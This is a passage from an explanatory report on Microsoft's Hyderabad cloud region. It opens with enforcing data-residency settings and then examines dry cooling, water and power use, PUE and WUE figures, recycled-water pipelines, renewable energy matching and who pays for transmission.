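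The bank should enforce whichever arrangement it chooses through Azure's settings rather than rely on staff to remember it. Administrators can block deployment types, so that an employee who tries to create a global deployment gets an error. The bank also has to block the reserved and batch versions of the global type. It needs a separate measure for "instant access", a trial feature that processes requests in any Azure region without a deployment, because a rule that blocks deployments may not cover it.

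## How much water and electricity the region uses

Microsoft says the Hyderabad region needs no water for cooling. This is probably true of the buildings it designed, but it has not published any readings. The design saves water near the site but needs more electricity, most of which comes from coal after dark. Microsoft also claims to match all its electricity use with renewable energy, but it does this annually and worldwide, so the claim is little evidence of what powers Hyderabad at any given hour.

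### How heat leaves the building

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 100 MW of IT load gives off as much heat as 50,000 two-kilowatt room heaters, and the cooling system has to move that heat outdoors day and night.

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Water carries heat from the computer halls to a cooling tower, where fans blow outside air through it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest flows back to the halls cooler. Evaporating about 1.5 litres of water removes 1 kWh of heat. Salts build up in the remaining water, so operators eventually have to drain it. Microsoft reuses this water two to five times before returning it to the local utility.

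Microsoft uses air-cooled chillers in Hyderabad. Liquid in a sealed loop picks up heat, either from the air in the halls or from metal plates on the chips, and carries it to the chiller. There a refrigerant absorbs the heat and turns to vapour. A compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans blow air over the refrigerant's coils to carry the heat away. The liquid in the loop then returns to the computers. Microsoft's newest AI data centres need an initial fill of water but use none in normal cooling, according to Axios' *Microsoft points to lower water use in AI era* (2026).

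The compressors use a lot of electricity, most of all in April and May. On a dry May afternoon the air in Hyderabad can reach 40°C, but a cooling tower can still bring water below 30°C through evaporation. An air-cooled chiller might have to heat its refrigerant to 55°C to shed heat into that air, while a chiller connected to a tower might need only 35°C. If both cool the loop to 20°C, the first has to lift the heat by 35 degrees and the second by 15, so even if both were perfectly efficient, the first would need more than twice as much electricity. The difference is much smaller on a December night, or in the monsoon, when the air is too humid for towers to work well.

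Microsoft can reduce this extra electricity use in Hyderabad by letting its computers run warmer, as it already does around Phoenix, Arizona, to save water.

### PUE and WUE

The industry uses two ratios to compare sites. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site with a PUE of 1.28 uses another 0.28 kWh, mostly for cooling, for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used for cooling and humidifying per kilowatt-hour of computer energy.

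Microsoft does not publish either ratio for India. The closest it comes is an average for Asia Pacific.

| Microsoft's own data centres, year to June 2025 | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| Americas | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| Asia Pacific | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.16 | 0.03 |

A year earlier, the Asia Pacific figures were 1.25 and 0.03, so water use per kilowatt-hour there rose about eightfold. The averages exclude leased buildings, such as the one in Elikatta, and any site that has not yet run for 12 months. The rest of the Hyderabad region may not be included until the year ending June 2028.

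A low WUE may not mean that a site uses little water. In its yearly environmental data, Microsoft (2026) reports that its own data centres in Asia Pacific drew 558 million litres of water. Singapore accounted for 423 million litres, 99 percent of which was recycled or otherwise unfit to drink. Counting all 558 million litres would give about 1.0 litre per kilowatt-hour of computer energy, but leaving out Singapore's non-drinking water gives 0.25, the WUE Microsoft publishes for Asia Pacific. This may be a coincidence, since the same calculation doesn't reproduce the figure for the Americas. But if Microsoft does leave out recycled water, it could report a WUE near zero for a Hyderabad site that evaporates treated sewage all year.

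For the same reason, Singapore's low WUE in an older Microsoft table may reflect the use of recycled water rather than water saved by using more electricity. The table gave Arizona a PUE of 1.18 and a WUE of 1.63, and Singapore a PUE of 1.34 and a WUE of 0.01.

### The trade-off for 100 MW

The cost of dry cooling is easier to work out for an imaginary site whose computers draw 100 MW all year. Each 0.1 added to the PUE then requires

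100 MW × 0.1 = 10 MW, and 10 MW × 8,760 hours = 87.6 GWh a year.

At India's average of about 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is roughly 61,000 tonnes of emissions.

Systemiq estimates that cooling a 100 MW site can take about 2 million litres of water a day, or 730 million litres a year. That works out to 0.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible because removing all the heat by evaporation would take 1.5 litres. India's planning standard for cities is 135 litres per person per day, so 2 million litres would supply about 15,000 residents for a day.

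Power plants also use water. India's rules allow an older coal plant with cooling towers to use up to 3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The table assumes that these plants supply all the extra electricity, which is close to the worst case.

| PUE added by dry cooling | Extra electricity a year | Water used at coal plants | Effect on total water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.6 GWh | 307 million litres | saves 423 million litres |
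| 0.2 | 175 GWh | 613 million litres | saves 117 million litres |
| 0.3 | 263 GWh | 920 million litres | uses 190 million litres more |

Dry cooling saves water overall if it adds less than about 0.24 to the PUE. Microsoft has not published the increase for Hyderabad, but 0.1 to 0.2 seems plausible in a hot city. The design therefore very probably saves water, though less than "zero" suggests. It would save more if the grid had more solar and wind power.

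The location of the water savings matters more than the total. The coal plants draw on other reservoirs and rivers, while evaporative cooling would take water from the area around Hyderabad. That area was already short of water before the summer of 2026, according to a conservationist quoted in The Pioneer's *Hyderabad's 1-GW data centre raises concerns over power and water use* (2026). Dry cooling is therefore the better choice for the villages near the sites. The Pioneer calculates that a separate 1 GW data centre planned for Hyderabad could need 20 million litres of water a day, but this figure is far too high for a site with air-cooled chillers.

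National totals are a poor guide to how much water a site like this would use. Das, in *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*, covers a white paper published by The Energy and Resources Institute, an Indian research institute, with Grundfos, a water technology company. According to the paper, India's data centres need 150 billion litres of cooling water a year for 1.5 GW of capacity. But evaporating enough water to remove all the heat from 1.5 GW of computers would take only about 20 billion litres a year, so the total either includes much more than cooling or is wrong. The paper's forecast of 358 billion litres for 8 GW in 2030 has the same problem.

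### What "zero water" leaves out

Puneet Chandok said in September, "We're not needing water in the first place by design." Open Magazine's *Microsoft's 'Zero-Water' Promise* points out that this describes a design, not measured performance through an Indian summer. The claim also covers only cooling. The buildings still need water for kitchens and toilets, and builders need it for concrete and dust control.

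At 45 litres per worker per day, a common Indian planning figure for offices, 180 workers would use about 3 million litres of water a year, less than half a percent of what evaporative cooling would use.

Microsoft did not design the building it leases from AdaniConneX in Elikatta, so that building's water use has to be considered separately. Adani claims to use air-based chillers in its data centres, according to Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*. But its parent company publishes only one water total for all its businesses, including mines and airports, so outsiders cannot check the claim for any one building.

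Water used by power plants is by far the largest omission. At a PUE of 1.28, a site whose computers draw 100 MW uses about 1,120 GWh a year. Down To Earth reports that fossil fuels supplied about 78 percent of India's electricity in 2024. If coal plants using 3.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour supplied that share of the site's electricity, they would need about 3 billion litres a year, four times what evaporative cooling would use. Microsoft's internal forecasts leave out this water, according to *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star.

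Microsoft has also promised to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning that it will restore more water than it consumes. According to Down To Earth, it has invested in at least eight water projects in India. Labanya Prakash Jena, a sustainable finance consultant, objects that restoring a lake in one place does nothing for wells that run dry in another. This objection matters less in Hyderabad if the cloud region uses almost no water there. The allegations about Tungakunta lake concern fences and waste, so neither the cooling design nor the restoration projects address them.

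### Whether Pune still evaporates water

Microsoft's record in its older Indian regions is a reason to read its claims carefully. In an April fact sheet on Hyderabad and Pune, Microsoft (2024) wrote, "Our facilities use air-cooled chillers, so no water is used for cooling." Yet its internal forecasts from 2025, obtained by the Times, put Pune's water needs at 1 billion litres in 2026 and 1.9 billion in 2030. At Systemiq's rate, 1 billion litres a year would cool about 137 MW by evaporation.

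After the Times asked about the forecasts, Microsoft cut its estimate for Pune to 237 million litres a year and declined to explain why. That is still about 650,000 litres a day, which is enough for the kitchens and toilets of 14,000 office workers and much more than the staff there could need.

The fact sheet and the forecasts can both be right if they cover different buildings. The forecasts include data centres that Microsoft leases, and the fact sheet may describe only those it owns. Most likely, some leased buildings in Pune still cool by evaporating water. Microsoft does use this method elsewhere. In June, it described improvements to its "direct-evaporatively cooled datacenters globally" (Microsoft, 2026).

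Microsoft's list of water and electricity use by location has no Indian entry, so it doesn't show how much the company's sites in Pune, Chennai or Mumbai use. The list covers sites that Microsoft owns, except the smallest, and the Asian and Pacific sites on it account for only about 13 percent of the electricity Microsoft uses in Asia. By October 2025 Microsoft had changed its Indian fact sheet to the future tense, writing that its facilities "will be built" with air-cooled chillers. The new wording is easier to defend and fits new buildings in Hyderabad better than old ones in Pune.

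### The wastewater pipeline to Chandanvelly

The state wants data centres to use treated sewage instead of fresh water. In July 2026 Hyderabad's water board invited companies to express interest in building two pipelines, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad water board to supply recycled water to data centres* (2026). One would run from the Attapur sewage treatment plant to Chandanvelly, and the other from Nagole to Future City, a new development. A private company would finance, build and run each pipeline, charge customers for the water and pay the board a royalty.

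The board expects customers on the Chandanvelly line to need 233 million litres a day by 2035. At Systemiq's rate, that much water would cool nearly 12 GW of computers by evaporation, more than twice the 5 GW the state hopes to have by 2029. The line would also serve factories and logistics parks, which may explain part of the forecast. For the rest, the board may be counting on the 11 GW of data centres in the state's signed memorandums, though companies may never build most of them.

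The pipelines are still at an early stage. In October the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, told officials to arrange supplies of treated water for uses other than drinking, according to webindia123's *Telangana* (2026). In November the board was still delivering the water by tanker. Srinivas (2026), in *HMWS&SB Promotes Water Conservation through Green Water Tankers*, reported deliveries of 1.1 million litres from 18 treatment plants. That is about half of what a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling would need in a day. Two weeks later the board was still taking steps towards pipelines for large projects, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

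Microsoft's Chandanvelly site probably won't use much of this water. The Siasat Daily does not name Microsoft as a customer, and a site with air-cooled chillers would need treated water only for toilets, gardens and further construction. The pipeline matters more to neighbouring factories and to data centres that cool with water.

It could still influence what Microsoft builds later. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it uses recycled or other non-drinking water for 74 percent of its needs in Quincy, Washington, and 79 percent in San Antonio, Texas. It could cool a future 100 MW building in Chandanvelly with less than 1 percent of the planned flow and avoid most of the extra electricity that dry cooling uses. The water would need further treatment first. Shashank Palur, a hydrologist at the research centre WELL Labs, told Down To Earth that India's standards for recycled water need to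 improve, and poorly treated water can corrode or clog cooling equipment.

### What the renewable contracts supply

Microsoft has signed long-term contracts for more than 1,000 MW of new solar and wind projects in India, of which over 630 MW are operating. These figures give the most the projects can generate in ideal conditions. Solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often turn slowly, so a mix of the two might average 25 percent of its maximum over a year:

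1,000 MW × 0.25 = 250 MW, and 630 MW × 0.25 ≈ 158 MW.

With an estimated IT load of 100 to 180 MW and a PUE of 1.28, the Hyderabad region would draw 128 to 230 MW if its computers ran at full power. The projects now operating could match the lower estimate, and the full 1,000 MW under contract could match the higher one, but the same contracts also have to cover Pune, Chennai and Mumbai. Once Microsoft finishes the first three Hyderabad centres planned in 2022, with 300 MW of IT load, the Hyderabad region alone could draw 384 MW, and Microsoft would need more contracts to match that.

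Under the contracts, a wind farm in another state supplies the national grid rather than the data centres directly. Hyderabad draws from the same grid, and Microsoft receives certificates for what the wind farm generated. The contracts also give developers a guaranteed buyer for many years, so they can borrow money to build projects that banks might otherwise refuse to finance. Each kilowatt-hour from these projects can replace one from coal or gas.

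### Annual and hourly matching

Microsoft's claim of 100 percent renewable electricity extends well beyond its Indian contracts. It means that the company matched its "annual global electricity consumption" with renewable energy in the year to June 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). To calculate the share, Microsoft adds the renewable electricity it generated or bought under long-term contracts to the renewable part of local grid power in some places, then divides the sum by its total consumption. Wind power generated in the United States in March can therefore offset coal power used in India in May. The Hyderabad region opened 13 months after that reporting year ended, so the result does not yet include it.

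The worldwide total is believable. Microsoft used about 37 billion kWh that year. By July 2026, 19 GW of its 40 GW of contracted projects were online, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*. At 25 percent of their maximum output, those 19 GW would generate about 42 billion kWh a year.

Hourly matching is a much harder test, because clean power has to be available in the same hour that a site uses it. Suppose a site draws a steady 128 MW and its owner contracts for 512 MW of solar capacity, which produces an average of 128 MW over the year. The annual match is 100 percent. But the solar farm produces far more than the site needs around noon and nothing at night. If it covers the full load for ten hours a day, the hourly match is 42 percent.

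Renewable energy developers told Systemiq that an Indian data centre could get up to about 80 percent of its power from wind and solar farms spread over several regions, combined with batteries. Microsoft aims to buy carbon-free electricity for every hour of its consumption by 2030, but it has not published an hourly figure for Hyderabad.

At night, Telangana gets its electricity mainly from coal, including from large plants at Ramagundam, Kothagudem and Yadadri. Dams on the Krishna river add a good deal of hydropower after a strong monsoon but much less by the end of the dry season. The state also imports power from the national grid, which relies mainly on coal after sunset too. At 10 p.m. in May, Microsoft's Hyderabad data centers therefore run mostly on coal power, even if the company later matches that electricity with solar power generated at noon.

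Microsoft says it will design its backup generators in India to run on renewable biofuel. This would reduce emissions only slightly, because a site with a reliable grid connection rarely runs its generators except to test them.

### Who pays for the power lines

The region will also need more power lines if data centres around Hyderabad grow as planned. In February 2025 the Ministry of Power told parliament that planners had designed a transmission system for the data centres expected at Shadnagar, near Microsoft's Elikatta site. The 1,500 MW expected there is more than a quarter of the ministry's 5,640 MW total for upcoming data centres in India.

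The ministry did not say who would pay. In India a large customer normally pays for the line and equipment that serve only its own site, so Microsoft is probably paying for its substation at Chandanvelly and the underground link to it. Transmission companies recover the cost of shared lines and substations from everyone who uses the network, partly through household electricity bills.

This arrangement is reasonable if the data centres open on time, because they will then use a lot of power and pay a large share of the charges. If demand reaches only 500 MW of the 1,500 MW, other customers will have to cover more of the cost of equipment they did not need. Telangana could prevent this by requiring companies that reserve power to pay for most of it whether or not they use it.
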